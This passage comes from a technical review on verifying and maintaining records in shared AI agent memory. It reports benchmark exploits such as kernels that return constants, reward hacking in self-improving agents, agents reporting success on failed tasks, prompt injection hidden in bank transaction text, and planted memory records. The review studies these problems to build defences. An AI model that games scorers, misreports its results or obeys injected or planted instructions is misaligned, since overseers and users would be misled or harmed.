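- The correct output hardly changes with the input, so a kernel can return a constant. One kernel of this kind appeared to be 124 times faster than PyTorch.
- The PyTorch version is needlessly slow. A kernel for multiplying by a diagonal matrix was 51 times faster, but only because the PyTorch code used an inefficient method.

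The diagonal-matrix kernel shows how an accurate measurement can mislead. The kernel works and is 51 times faster than the code it was timed against, but an agent that reads "51 times faster than PyTorch" in shared memory would be wrong to expect a similar speedup over competently written PyTorch.

The new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input sizes and several sets of starting values, so that hard-coded answers fail. It also times kernels in more than one way. Under these conditions, the best kernels for a network's forward calculations were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch. But when Lange and colleagues tried input sizes that the system hadn't optimised for, kernels for two simple operations lost performance, while the kernel for a larger block of an image network kept its advantage. Agents should therefore store the tested input sizes with each speed-up.

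Compiling a kernel takes at least a minute, so the researchers also had language models screen candidates before the hardware test. Three model verifiers checked for compilation, memory and numerical errors, and were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time, respectively. That accuracy would be poor for an admission gate, but the final decision still depended on the hardware test. For forward calculations, screening raised the share of tested kernels that were valid from 55–70% to 80–85%.

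### Speeds that no chip can reach

Some false speed-ups are physically impossible, and arithmetic alone is enough to find them. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, explains how to calculate the shortest possible time for an operation.

The example is multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers on an Nvidia H100 chip, in a format that uses two bytes per number. The multiplication takes about $2\times4096^3$, or 137 billion, operations. The chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so the calculation takes at least

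$$\frac{137\times10^{9}}{990\times10^{12}}\approx 0.138\text{ milliseconds}.$$

Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. This can overlap with the arithmetic, so the minimum total time is the larger of the two figures, 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel with a recorded time below that hasn't done the full computation, even if it passed the correctness check. Real kernels never use the chip perfectly, so a time close to the minimum is also worth checking.

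The limit also caps the possible speed-up. If PyTorch needs 0.2 milliseconds for this multiplication, no kernel that does the full multiplication can be more than about 1.4 times faster. A harness could check this automatically for every kernel before storing it. The check would catch a kernel that does nothing, but not the diagonal-matrix case, where the kernel does the computation but the comparison is unfair. To catch that case, the harness should also compare PyTorch's time with the limit, because a baseline dozens of times slower than the hardware allows is easy to beat.

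The Stanford team also resized the tasks to run for between 1 and 15 milliseconds. Many had finished in microseconds, so the fixed delay of starting a kernel hid the difference between good and bad kernels. A new option draws inputs from several random distributions, which exposes kernels that work only on certain kinds of input. The team still advises inspecting any high-scoring output by hand, because models keep finding new exploits after developers patch the old ones. *Kevin* (2025) reports that a model trained to write kernels sometimes copied the reference code instead, and that its developers had to add strict rules against this.

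### Attacking the scorer first

Sakana learned of the flaw from strangers after publication. Developers can instead use agents to look for such flaws before anyone relies on the scorer. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how many scorers have them. They gave three leading models 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work and told the models to pass without doing the task. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Because the models were told to cheat, this figure shows how many tasks allow cheating, not how often agents cheat unprompted.

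The repair loop has three roles:

1. A hacker agent tries to earn full marks without solving the task, with up to three attempts per round.
2. A fixer agent edits the scorer to block whatever worked.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. The harness keeps the fix only if the honest solution still passes.

The loop repeats until the hacker fails, up to ten times per task. It has to repeat because many tasks have several weaknesses, and blocking one leaves the others open. A fix for one task also applies to the other tasks that use the same scorer.

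Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly small model, as both hacker and fixer, then attacked the repaired scorers with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Attack by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, with known exploits to copy | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, without hints | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, with known exploits to copy | 50% | 39% |
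| Terminal Bench, without hints | 39% | 17% |

The difference between the benchmarks is unsurprising, because the KernelBench tasks in the study all use one scorer, while Terminal Bench has a separate scorer for each task. Each KernelBench fix therefore protects every task, and the shared scorer is also why the researchers concentrated their attacks on one task. On Terminal Bench, more than a third of the known exploits still worked after repair. A company whose agents do many unrelated jobs is likely to see results closer to those on Terminal Bench.

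The study also provides some evidence for hiding the scoring code. On one KernelBench task, hackers that could read the code found a particular exploit twice, while hackers without the code did not find it in 49 attempts. Two successes are too few to estimate a rate, but the researchers found access to the code useful enough to make it part of the repair loop.

Fixes meant to stop exploits can also block honest work. To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used a single reference solution as the solver. The fixer then banned a legitimate way of loading kernel code, and the mistake went undetected because the reference solution didn't use that method. An honest solver has to try different approaches to reveal such errors.

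### Why a selection set wears out

Even with a perfect scorer, a fixed set of tasks becomes less informative with reuse. Suppose a change alters the outcome on one task in ten and is as likely to break a task as to fix it, so it gains nothing over all possible tasks. On a set of 50 selection tasks, it alters about five outcomes, and the net effect has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. If an agent tries 20 such changes, the best will appear to gain about 8 points. Testing on different tasks will show that this gain doesn't generalize, but rerunning the same tasks with new seeds won't, because the changed agent really does solve more of those 50 tasks.

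Every decision also reveals something about the selection tasks. If the gate answers only "keep" or "reject", a search with $k$ decisions can end in at most $2^k$ different ways. A standard argument treats these as $2^k$ candidates fixed in advance and allows for the luckiest. If the $n$ selection tasks are an independent random sample and each scores pass or fail, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the final selection score exceeds the true success rate by no more than

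$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 20 decisions, 200 tasks and $\delta=5\%$, the ceiling is about 21 points. With 1,000 tasks, it is about 9. These are worst-case figures, and a typical search overstates its score by much less. To hold the ceiling steady, a team has to add selection tasks roughly in proportion to the number of decisions. Giving the agent exact scores, or naming the tasks that a change fixed, reveals more than "keep" or "reject" and raises the ceiling. The final test set becomes less reliable for the same reason if developers repeatedly use it to choose between systems.

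*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, tested agents built on three leading models. The agents improved programs using a public set of tests, and the researchers scored the results on held-out tasks. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the public score without raising the held-out one. On ALE-Bench, which covers algorithm design, the figure was 46.8%. This share rose with the length of the search, from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after 100.

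The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, but its definition also includes lucky measurements and ordinary overfitting to the public tests, so 73.8% isn't the share of agents that cheated. The cause matters less for a shared memory, because a gate that stored every program with a higher public score would still have a contamination rate of at least 73.8% on KernelBench.

The researchers also tried having agents critique their own work, either at random moments or after a suspicious jump in score. These critiques lowered the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 points in some settings. They had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and sometimes made the problem worse.

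Hidden tests can also run alongside a search. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 machine-learning problems. An agent can submit as often as it likes and sees a validation score each time. Scoring runs in a separate container that the agent can't enter. Whenever a submission sets a new best validation score, the harness also runs it on hidden tests and doesn't show the agent the result.

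In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 was speeding up text generation on ordinary processors. Its best validation score could only rise, since the curve tracks the best so far, but the hidden score of the leading submission fell at one point. A gate that looked only at validation would have replaced a better program with a worse one. Bespoke Labs also compares the two scores for each model, while warning that a gap alone doesn't prove overfitting. (The hidden tests might simply be harder.)

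Another Bespoke Labs experiment is encouraging for memories that pass this kind of test, because it shows that a single sentence can give a later agent much of the real gain from a long search. Bespoke Labs condensed what agents had learned in long runs into a one-sentence hint, then gave the hint to an agent in a much shorter run. Over 22 tasks, the hint raised Claude Opus 5's average hidden-test reward from 0.441 to 0.547, about 70% of the way to its full-search result of 0.592. Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 0.403 to 0.447, almost matching its full-search result of 0.449.

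### Testing an edit before submitting it

A gate at the end of each round determines which changes are kept, but it does little to help the agent propose better ones. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the agent can test a draft first. In this system, an executor agent fixes software faults, and an optimiser agent reads the executor's failures and edits the executor's harness. In some versions, the optimiser can also rewrite its own instructions, tools and notes.

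The tasks came in three separate sets, with 110 for training, 50 for validation and 108 for the final test. The researchers ran the same optimiser with and without a tool for trying a draft edit on a training task. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved.

| Optimiser | Version with the best validation score | Version from the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 33.95% | 33.95% |
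| Fixed, can't test drafts | 39.20% | 35.80% |
| Fixed, can test drafts | 39.81% | 37.65% |
| Rewrites itself, can't test drafts | 31.79% | 31.79% |
| Rewrites itself, can test drafts | 41.05% | 41.05% |

Testing made little difference to the selected version's score with the fixed optimiser, but raised it by more than nine points with the optimiser that rewrote itself. Without tests, the self-rewriting optimiser wrote unconfirmed lessons into its own harness, and none of its later rounds beat the starting version on validation. The gate therefore correctly kept the starting harness and rejected every later version. The 31.79% is a second measurement of the harness that scored 33.95% in the top row, so differences of about two points mean little in this table. Each row also comes from a single search.

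Drafts need testing because they often fail. In the study's logs, a draft edit fixed a failing task it was meant to fix in only 17 of 170 trials. The edits that the optimisers submitted fixed 148 validation tasks but broke 134 others, counting only changes confirmed by a rerun. Half of all changes in validation outcomes were not confirmed, so the full VERSE system counts a task as fixed only after two passes.

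Wang and colleagues added VERSE to four existing optimisers. With self-rewriting, VERSE beat the original optimiser in all 16 comparisons, by 0.6 to 10.3 points, including on newer tasks in five programming languages. Without self-rewriting, it did worse than the original in eight of the 16. In one of those cases, the optimiser tested its drafts only on tasks that were already failing, so it could not detect when an edit broke something that used to work. Optimisers that could rewrite themselves learned to test on working tasks too, and did so in 34 of 81 trials, compared with 2 of 89 for those that could not.

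Testing drafts takes only 2% to 7% of all the executor's runs, but having the tool isn't enough to improve results. For another of the four optimisers, in its fixed form, removing the tool hardly changed the result (37.96% with it, 37.65% without). That optimiser's drafts failed in all of its first nine trials, and it stopped testing after the second round.

### Tests that reject correct work

A benchmark can also fail a correct solution. In SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents, an agent must fix a real fault in open-source software, working from a description of the problem without seeing the tests. Some tests check that the fault is gone, and others check that everything else still works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500, partly to exclude problems whose tests reject valid fixes.

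Many of those tests remained after the review. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases, about 82 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a specific implementation that the description didn't specify, so a working fix could still fail.

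The 59.4% applies only to hard problems, because OpenAI chose to audit the ones that a model kept failing. The 82 problems counted in that figure still make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the audit didn't examine 362 of the benchmark's problems.

These faults lower admission recall, meaning that the memory leaves out more good records. In a system that also learns from failures, as ReasoningBank does, a faulty test that fails a correct fix may also cause the memory to store a warning against that fix for later agents.

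When a gate compares two versions of an agent on the whole set, faulty tasks do less harm because both versions usually fail them. They can still skew the comparison if only one version has learned the specific implementation a test expects. OpenAI found that leading models could sometimes reproduce the original human fix from their training data, which lets them pass these narrow tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the company later audited that benchmark too and found serious problems in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, again including overly strict tests.

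A team that builds its own gate can look for faulty tests as OpenAI did, by starting with tasks that capable agents keep failing and having a person read the attempts and the test. It can also run known correct solutions through the gate. Liu and colleagues ran 158 reference solutions through their checker for misused commands in chip-design scripts, and it raised no false alarms. They describe this as a sanity check rather than a guarantee. One correct solution per task can't show whether the gate accepts other correct solutions, so the team should write several for each task, using different methods.

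## Records that passed the check and later mislead

An admission gate can show only that a record was correct when an agent submitted it, for the tasks and inputs the gate tested. A correct record can go out of date. A method can complete the task but cause damage while doing so. An attacker can also write a record that looks like a past success.

### When the tool changes

Suppose the memory holds a correct procedure for adding a contact. The procedure sends the phone number in a field called "phone". A database query confirmed the first contact, and a clean rerun with another name also passed. Months later, the supplier renames the field "mobile". The server still accepts requests that use the old name but ignores the number, so every agent that follows the record creates a contact without a phone number and reports success.

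For *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built three services that behave this way: a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. One version of the calendar, for example, expects participants under "attendees" and the other under "guests". A request written for the old version gets the same reply as a correct one.

An agent first did a task on one version, and a program confirmed that the stored result was right. The agent then got a similar task on either the same version or the other one. For comparison, some agents got only the second task. Agents could always find the current documentation with one search, but in some runs it was incomplete. For example, it might list priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 is the most urgent.

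| Documentation | No experience | Experience of the current version | Experience of the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

When documentation was incomplete, valid experience raised the success rate on the second task by 37 percentage points, pooled over six models. Outdated experience lowered it to 40 points below that of agents with no prior experience.

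The agents rarely noticed that they had failed. With complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with a report that the task was done. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting. Even when the tool's definition in the prompt listed "guests", agents often wrote "attendees".

The memory's form affected the size of the loss. In a set of tasks that agents could hardly do without their earlier experience, the loss from outdated experience was 53 points when it was still in the conversation and 20 to 30 points when the agent had saved it as notes or a script. Repetition made the problem worse, with success after a change falling from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. A memory system that counts each further success as support for a record will therefore give that record its highest rating when agents are least likely to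 check it.

### Reading the result back

Agents that used the old form usually corrected the mistake if they read the result back (94 of 97 runs). But only 30% of agents read the result back after doing the earlier task themselves, and 46% succeeded. When the researchers instead gave agents a hand-written history that included a read-back step, 84% copied that step along with the call, and 88% succeeded.

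The check accounts for about 30 of the 42 points of difference, because a hand-written history without it gave 58% success. This suggests that storing the check as part of the procedure would be an easy way to improve the records. A record might read, "Add the contact, then open it and confirm that the phone number is there." Xu and colleagues tested the check only within a conversation, so its effect in a shared memory is unknown.

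They also tried adding a notice or an instruction to the second task.

| Added to the task | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | not given |
| Instruction to read the documentation | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to read back the result | 91% | 69% |

Reading the documentation helps only if it contains the answer, so reading back the result is safer. When the model does this itself, it makes 6.5 to 10.6 calls per task instead of about three. Having the service return the stored entry after every write took fewer calls and raised success from 45% to 79%. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong entry and didn't correct it. A harness that runs its own database query after the write would avoid the extra model calls and avoid relying on the agent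 to catch errors.

The services are synthetic, and each change affects one detail. Real updates often change several things at once and produce some errors, which should make them easier to notice. None of the six models is a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. But silent changes seem realistic. Xu and colleagues cite another study in which four of five production services ignored an unrecognised field and returned no error.

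### Limits that nobody rechecks

A record can also become outdated when the evidence behind it changes. An agent can discover this by following a link to the original source. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents follow such links.

In the main scenario, an agent has to respond to falling business figures. It inherits six one-line memories, each linked to a source, and may open two of the sources before deciding. One memory is a warning that a targeted discount lost customers and should not be used again. That warning was withdrawn in a later record, which the agent also sees if it opens the memory's source.

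Agents opened that source in about 20% of cases. When Nakayashiki removed the warning from the memory's text, they opened it in 67%, so a firmly worded warning seems to discourage checking. The agents followed the outdated warning in 116 of 150 decisions (77.3%). When the harness used one of the two openings to show them the right source, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

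That harness knew in advance which memory mattered, which a real one would not. Two other remedies are more practical:

- **A larger budget.** In a later experiment, agents checked the source in 17.0% of cases when they could open two and in 88.7% when they could open four. Picking at random would give 33% and 67%.
- **A rule about where to look.** One sentence told agents to prefer memories that state a limit on an action they are considering. In a store with three such limits, one of them outdated, this raised the share of up-to-date decisions by 89 points.

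Showing the date of the latest source beside each memory did not clearly help.

The outdated warning in this study made agents too cautious, so they missed a discount. An outdated permission, such as "this supplier's invoices need no approval", could do more harm, but the study didn't test one. The scenarios are also artificial, so 77.3% isn't an estimate of how often real agents act on outdated limits.

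### Retiring a record when the evidence turns

An agent with an outdated memory can do worse than one with no memory, so there needs to be some way to retire records. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this using later evidence.

Each record has a key, which identifies what the record is about, and a value. For example, the key might be "tool for reading sales files" and the value the name of a tool. Two records conflict if they have the same key and different values. Whenever new evidence arrives for a key, TEPA counts it for or against the active record. With $s$ observations in support and $f$ against, the record's score is

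$$q=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

TEPA archives a record if its overall score $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if its recent success rate falls below 0.34 once there are at least three outcomes. The second rule matters most for well-established records, because a record with 20 successes would need 49 contradictions before $q$ fell below 0.3.

The researchers tested this on streams of tasks in which the right tool changed partway through. The table gives success rates for the period when the old records were wrong.

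| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
| Append-only | 21.0% |
| New successes replace old ones | 21.0% |
| Clear the memory after a detected failure | 79.6% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

Replacing old records with new successes didn't help because the agent kept choosing the outdated tool, so it produced no new success to replace the old record. Favouring recent records did about as badly. Clearing the whole memory worked fairly well but threw out records that were still correct.

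A simple program chose the actions in these tests, and it followed whatever the memory returned. Language models sometimes ignore their memories, so the figures show that the retirement rule works but don't predict how much a real agent would gain. In another test, a language model answered questions about facts that had changed. TEPA scored 89.0%, the same as replacing each old fact with the new one, while append-only memory scored 58.3%. Replacement is therefore enough when somebody states the new fact, and TEPA's added complexity is useful when the agent has to infer the change from its failures.

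When an agent fails after following an outdated record, the memory must record that run as a failure. If the harness relied on the agents' own reports, nearly every failed run in *Experience Rot* would count as support for the outdated record. To retire such records, the harness therefore has to check the end state after later uses as well as after the original attempt.

### Methods that succeed and are unsafe

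An agent can add a contact by logging in with an administrator's password it found in a shared file. The contact exists and a rerun works, so a lesson recommending the password would pass every test of success described so far.

In *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, Li and Zhu (2026) measured how learning from success affects security in a simulated online bank. Agents learned from 22 banking tasks that contained no attacks. The researchers then tested them on new versions of ordinary tasks and on tasks where an attacker had hidden instructions in data the agent might read, such as a transaction description. They compared an agent that had learned nothing with agents using ReasoningBank or SkillOpt, which keeps edits to an instruction document if they raise a validation score.

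| Agent | Ordinary tasks solved | Attacker's text reached the agent | Attack succeeded | Unauthorised account change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 74.1% | 82.0% | 49.6% | 58.3% |
| SkillOpt | 83.7% | 94.3% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| ReasoningBank | 85.9% | 80.2% | 47.4% | 59.5% |

SkillOpt made the agent better at banking and more likely to make changes that nobody had authorised. No attack succeeded unless the agent had read the attacker's text, so the attack success rate is the chance of reading the text multiplied by the chance of obeying it:

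$$0.820\times0.605\approx0.496 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.943\times0.562\approx0.530.$$

The first product is for the agent that had learned nothing, and the second is for SkillOpt's agent, which was slightly less likely to obey the text but read it more often. Its learned instructions included looking through past transactions and referenced files before acting. This is sensible for ordinary tasks, but it also leads the agent to places where an attacker can leave text.

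SkillOpt's gate accepted a new skill in all three repetitions of the experiment. It could not detect the added risk because its validation tasks contained no attacks. A success test only checks whether the required result occurred, while a safety test must also check what else changed and what the agent does when its inputs are hostile.

Li and Zhu's test for unauthorised changes could be part of an admission gate. It runs the correct solution from the same starting point and compares the resulting accounts with those the agent left. Any extra transfer, altered payment or changed password counts as a failure. With SkillOpt, the test found 62 runs in which the agent made an unauthorised change without achieving the attacker's goal. A similar test for the contact database would confirm that the new contact exists and that every other entry is unchanged. It wouldn't reveal the borrowed password,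 which is a reason to check the action log too.

A low attack success rate can also be misleading. A third system, Agent Workflow Memory, had a rate of only 19.5%, but its stored workflows contained actions written as text that the harness didn't execute, and in 70% of runs the agent used no tools. After the researchers removed the faulty formatting, the agent solved about as many ordinary tasks as before learning, and the attack success rate rose to 57.5%.

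A separate program replayed all 3,865 completed runs and recalculated their scores, and every score matched. This makes a scoring error unlikely, but it doesn't show that the effect would recur with another model or bank. The study used one main model and repeated the learning process three times. SkillOpt's unauthorised changes rose each time, by 0.7, 12.2 and 17.8 points. Its attack success rate rose twice and fell once, so the average increase of 3.4 points is weak evidence. ReasoningBank's results show that an agent can learn without becoming easier to attack.

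### Records planted by an attacker

Attackers can also plant false successes, choosing the task each record concerns and wording it so that later agents are likely to retrieve it. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) showed that an outsider with no direct access to an agent's memory could insert such records through documents the agent read while working. The records looked like past successes and recommended unsafe habits, such as skipping tests. Later agents with similar tasks retrieved and followed them, and the effect lasted across sessions until somebody cleared the memory. The experiment used one agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model.

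Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, examined what happens once harmful content is already in the memory. They gave twelve models 104 tasks in which an ordinary request could trigger a harmful stored rule. Unsafe outcomes ranged from 3.8% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.3% with GLM-4.7-Flash, and averaged 42%. When the harmful instructions came from outside material such as emails and web pages, the average was only 9%. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, but the gap fits the researchers' view that agents rarely question their own memories. (Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge that scored every run, which is a reason for some caution about its lead.)

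Here too, completing the task did not show that the agent had acted safely. GPT-5.4 completed the legitimate part of the task 78% of the time but had unsafe outcomes in 38.5% of tasks. A gate that checked only the legitimate part would have passed many of the unsafe attempts.

The memory in *MemoryGraft* did not record where its entries came from, so nothing distinguished planted successes from real ones. A planted record doesn't come from a real run, so requiring a matching log written by the harness should stop many such records, provided that agents can write to the memory only through the gate. Neither study tested this defence. It wouldn't stop an attacker who gets an agent to actually carry out an unsafe procedure, because that run would leave a genuine log.

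### Maintaining the memory

Since no entry check can settle these cases, records need maintenance after admission. The research suggests a procedure with four steps:

1. Store each record with its provenance, the conditions of its test, and a list of the other records it relied on.
2. Set a date or an event that triggers a new test.
3. If a record fails, quarantine it, which means that agents can no longer retrieve it but the memory keeps it.
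4. Find the records derived from it, withdraw them, and rebuild whatever the remaining evidence supports.

No study here tests all four steps together, and the evidence for each varies.

A useful entry for the contact procedure would name the run, the query that found the contact, the date, the version of the form and the earlier records in the agent's prompt. Current formats leave some of this out. *MemShift* (2026) compares three portable formats for agent memory and finds that all carry provenance, but none stores the version of the definitions a derived record depended on. If a company changes "active customer" from a purchase in the past year to one in the past month, no one can tell from such a memory which records used the old meaning. Similarly, *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that only 38% of 24 research agent systems released the seeds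 or logs needed to reproduce a run.

Storing these details does little if only the agent reads them. Xu and colleagues found that outdated experience still caused a 20-point loss when a memory file noted the service's version, compared with 27 points without the note. The harness should compare the versions itself and withhold records that no longer match.

**Triggers for a new test.** TEPA's experiments support retiring a record after later failures. None of these studies tests expiry dates, so they are only a proposal. An expired record would have to pass a new test, whereas the recency rules that failed in TEPA's experiments just ranked older records lower. A change to a tool's definition is another sensible trigger. It would catch the renamed "phone" field, but not a priority scale that was reversed while the definition stayed the same.

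Detecting such silent changes requires occasional end-state checks during ordinary use. If the harness checks one use in ten at random, a record that has begun to fail every time will mislead ten agents on average, counting the one whose run exposes it. If the harness waits for three failed checks, the average rises to thirty. Records that agents use often, or that control payments, therefore deserve more frequent checks.

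Quarantine is the best-tested step. When Zhou and colleagues switched off revocation in TEPA, success after the reversal fell from 95.0% to 21.1%. Keeping the old record is useful because a change may later be undone, or a failure may be the verifier's mistake. One version of TEPA tests a candidate record on three tasks before activating it: one it should help with, one where it might do harm, and one from an unrelated area. This helped when users' preferences changed, but over the whole test the agent did no better than one without a memory.

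It seems reasonable to quarantine most records after their first failed end-state check and rerun the procedure from a clean start before deciding whether to keep them. A false alarm then means one rerun and a short period without the record.

**Withdrawing derived records.** Suppose record 12 is the outdated contact procedure. An agent used it to write record 31, a script for importing a whole customer list, and another agent combined records 18 and 31 into record 50, a guide for new staff. Removing only record 12 leaves its mistake in records 31 and 50.

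*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) addresses this with a graph of the memory's records, in which a link from one record to another means the first helped produce the second. When record 12 fails, the system follows the links and withdraws records 12, 31 and 50 at once, before attempting any repair. It then builds new versions, checks them, and republishes only those whose sources are valid. Record 18 stays in use throughout, and a new record 50 can be built on it.

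The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that a scheme of this kind cut agents' exposure to invalid memories to nearly zero. It adds that the scheme needs a complete graph, and that systems often destroy the links when they compress many records into a summary. Another survey, *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), describes it as an open question how reliably withdrawal reaches derived records across different systems.

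Deciding what counts as a link is also difficult. A harness can log which records were in an agent's prompt, but not which ones the agent used. If it links a new record to everything in the prompt, it may withdraw many correct records after one failure, because agents often ignore the lessons they retrieve. Linking only the sources that the agent names may miss others that influenced the new record. For a shared memory, linking everything in the prompt seems safer, as long as the withdrawn records stay in quarantine and can return after a check.

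Repairing the memory does not undo what the agents have already done. *MemTX* (2026) proposes reversing actions where possible and logging the rest as irreversible. In the contact example, someone still has to find the customers whose phone numbers never reached the database and ask for the numbers again.

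## Choosing how strict to be and measuring whether the gate works

The more false records get past the gate, the more maintenance the memory needs later. Admission precision depends on the same three numbers as the contamination formula given earlier: the share of candidates that are correct (now written $b$), the admission recall $r$, and the share of false candidates that the gate admits (now written $f$). Out of $N$ candidates, $bN$ are correct and the gate admits $brN$ of them. It also admits $(1-b)fN$ false ones. Dividing the correct admissions by all admissions gives

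$$\text{precision}=\frac{br}{br+(1-b)f}.$$

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives $r=0.82$ and $f=0.12$ for the two-model review described earlier. The table applies those rates to 1,000 candidates from an easy pool and 1,000 from a hard one.

| | 80% of candidates correct | 30% of candidates correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records admitted | 656 of 800 | 246 of 300 |
| False records admitted | 24 of 200 | 84 of 700 |
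| Precision | 96.5% | 74.5% |

The same calculation is simpler in odds, the number of correct records for each false one. The gate multiplies the odds by $r/f$:

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{r}{f}.$$

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) builds a theory of checking on this rule. The paper is a single-author preprint, but the rule itself is just Bayes' theorem. Here $r/f$ is about 6.8, so odds of 4 to 1 become about 27 to 1. Admitting every correct record would raise $r/f$ by only about a fifth, while halving $f$ would double it.

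Reaching 95% precision on the hard pool requires a ratio of about 44. Two such gates in a row would reach 47 if their errors were independent, though they would admit only 67% of the correct records. But reviewers often make the same mistakes, and *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) points out that agents may also agree because they share prompts, tools or context.

### Gates that make the memory worse

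A gate with a ratio of 1 is no better than random deletion, and one below 1 is worse. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several admission rules on teams of six agents in fictional scenarios. The table below shows the results with Claude Opus 5, with the ratio calculated from the other two columns.

| Admission rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Ratio |
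|---|---|---|---|
| Cited source supports the claim, no contradiction in view | 67.2% | 52.9% | 0.8 |
| Model judge | 47.3% | 43.5% | 0.9 |
| Two independent sources support it | 25.0% | 10.8% | 0.4 |
| Fresh source labelled authoritative, no contradiction | 12.0% | 34.8% | 2.9 |

The independent-sources rule rejects three quarters of the false claims but also nearly nine tenths of the true ones. With unrestricted sharing, the agents produced only about 56 false claims in 100 scenarios, which may be too few to distinguish the judge's 0.9 from 1. The authoritative-source rule did best, but it relies on each claim's source label. When a reworded copy of a false claim carried the label of an official register, the model that later read the memory repeated the claim in 70% of cases.

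### Why a gate can pass its test and then fail

A team usually tests its gate on tasks with known answers, and these tasks tend to be easy. On harder tasks, $b$ falls and precision falls with it, as happened in the hard pool.

An average can hide this. If half the candidates come from the easy pool above and half from the hard one, overall precision is 89%, even though a quarter of the records about hard tasks are false.

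The gate's own error rates can also change as problems get harder. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges accepted a smaller share of correct answers on harder problems. A judge often solves the problem itself and compares answers, so it rejects a correct answer when its own is wrong. Difficulty had no consistent effect on the share of wrong answers the judges caught.

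The share of wrong answers the judge caught did depend on which model wrote them. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, whereas a strong model can make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. The share of wrong answers accepted, $f$, therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Even if the judge had accepted every correct answer, its ratio would have fallen from about 3 to 1.2.

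A stronger agent also gets more answers right, which raises $b$ and offsets some of the loss. The models are old now, but it still seems sound to measure $b$, $r$ and $f$ separately for easy and hard tasks, and again after changing the agent's model.

In real use, unlike in a test, agents can also retry. If each false candidate has a 12% chance of passing and an agent submits five on the same task, the chance that at least one passes is 47%, assuming the verdicts are independent. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modelled agents that keep trying until a verifier accepts an answer. When a false acceptance did ten times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the best number of attempts was zero for almost all models of that time. A harness should therefore limit resubmissions and count them.

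### What should make a gate stricter

Adding a second reviewer blocks more false records but also loses more correct ones. In the easy pool, using both reviewers instead of reviewer A alone blocks 56 more false records and loses 64 more correct ones, so the second reviewer is worthwhile only if the harm from a false record exceeds the benefit of a correct one by more than about 14%. In the hard pool, assuming the same error rates, the second reviewer blocks 196 more false records and loses only 24 more correct ones, so it is worthwhile even if the harm is only an eighth of the benefit.

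A long list of requirements also loses correct records, because each requirement gives the verifier another chance to reject one by mistake. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) calls this accumulated verification noise. If a correct record has to pass ten requirements and the verifier gets each one right 97% of the time, only 74% of correct records get through.

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), the gate can follow a weak check with a stronger one that uses more resources. Let $w$ be the probability, after the weak check, that a candidate is correct. Let $H$ be the harm from storing a false record and $V$ the value lost by rejecting a correct one, both in units where running one strong check counts as a loss of 1. Admitting the candidate then has an expected loss of $(1-w)H$, and rejecting it has an expected loss of $wV$. The best policy is to reject if $w$ is below $1/V$, admit if $w$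 is above $1-1/H$, and use the strong check in between.

The table uses invented values to show how the thresholds move.

| Situation | $H$ | $V$ | Reject below | Admit above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reads the memory | 5 | 2 | 50% | 80% |
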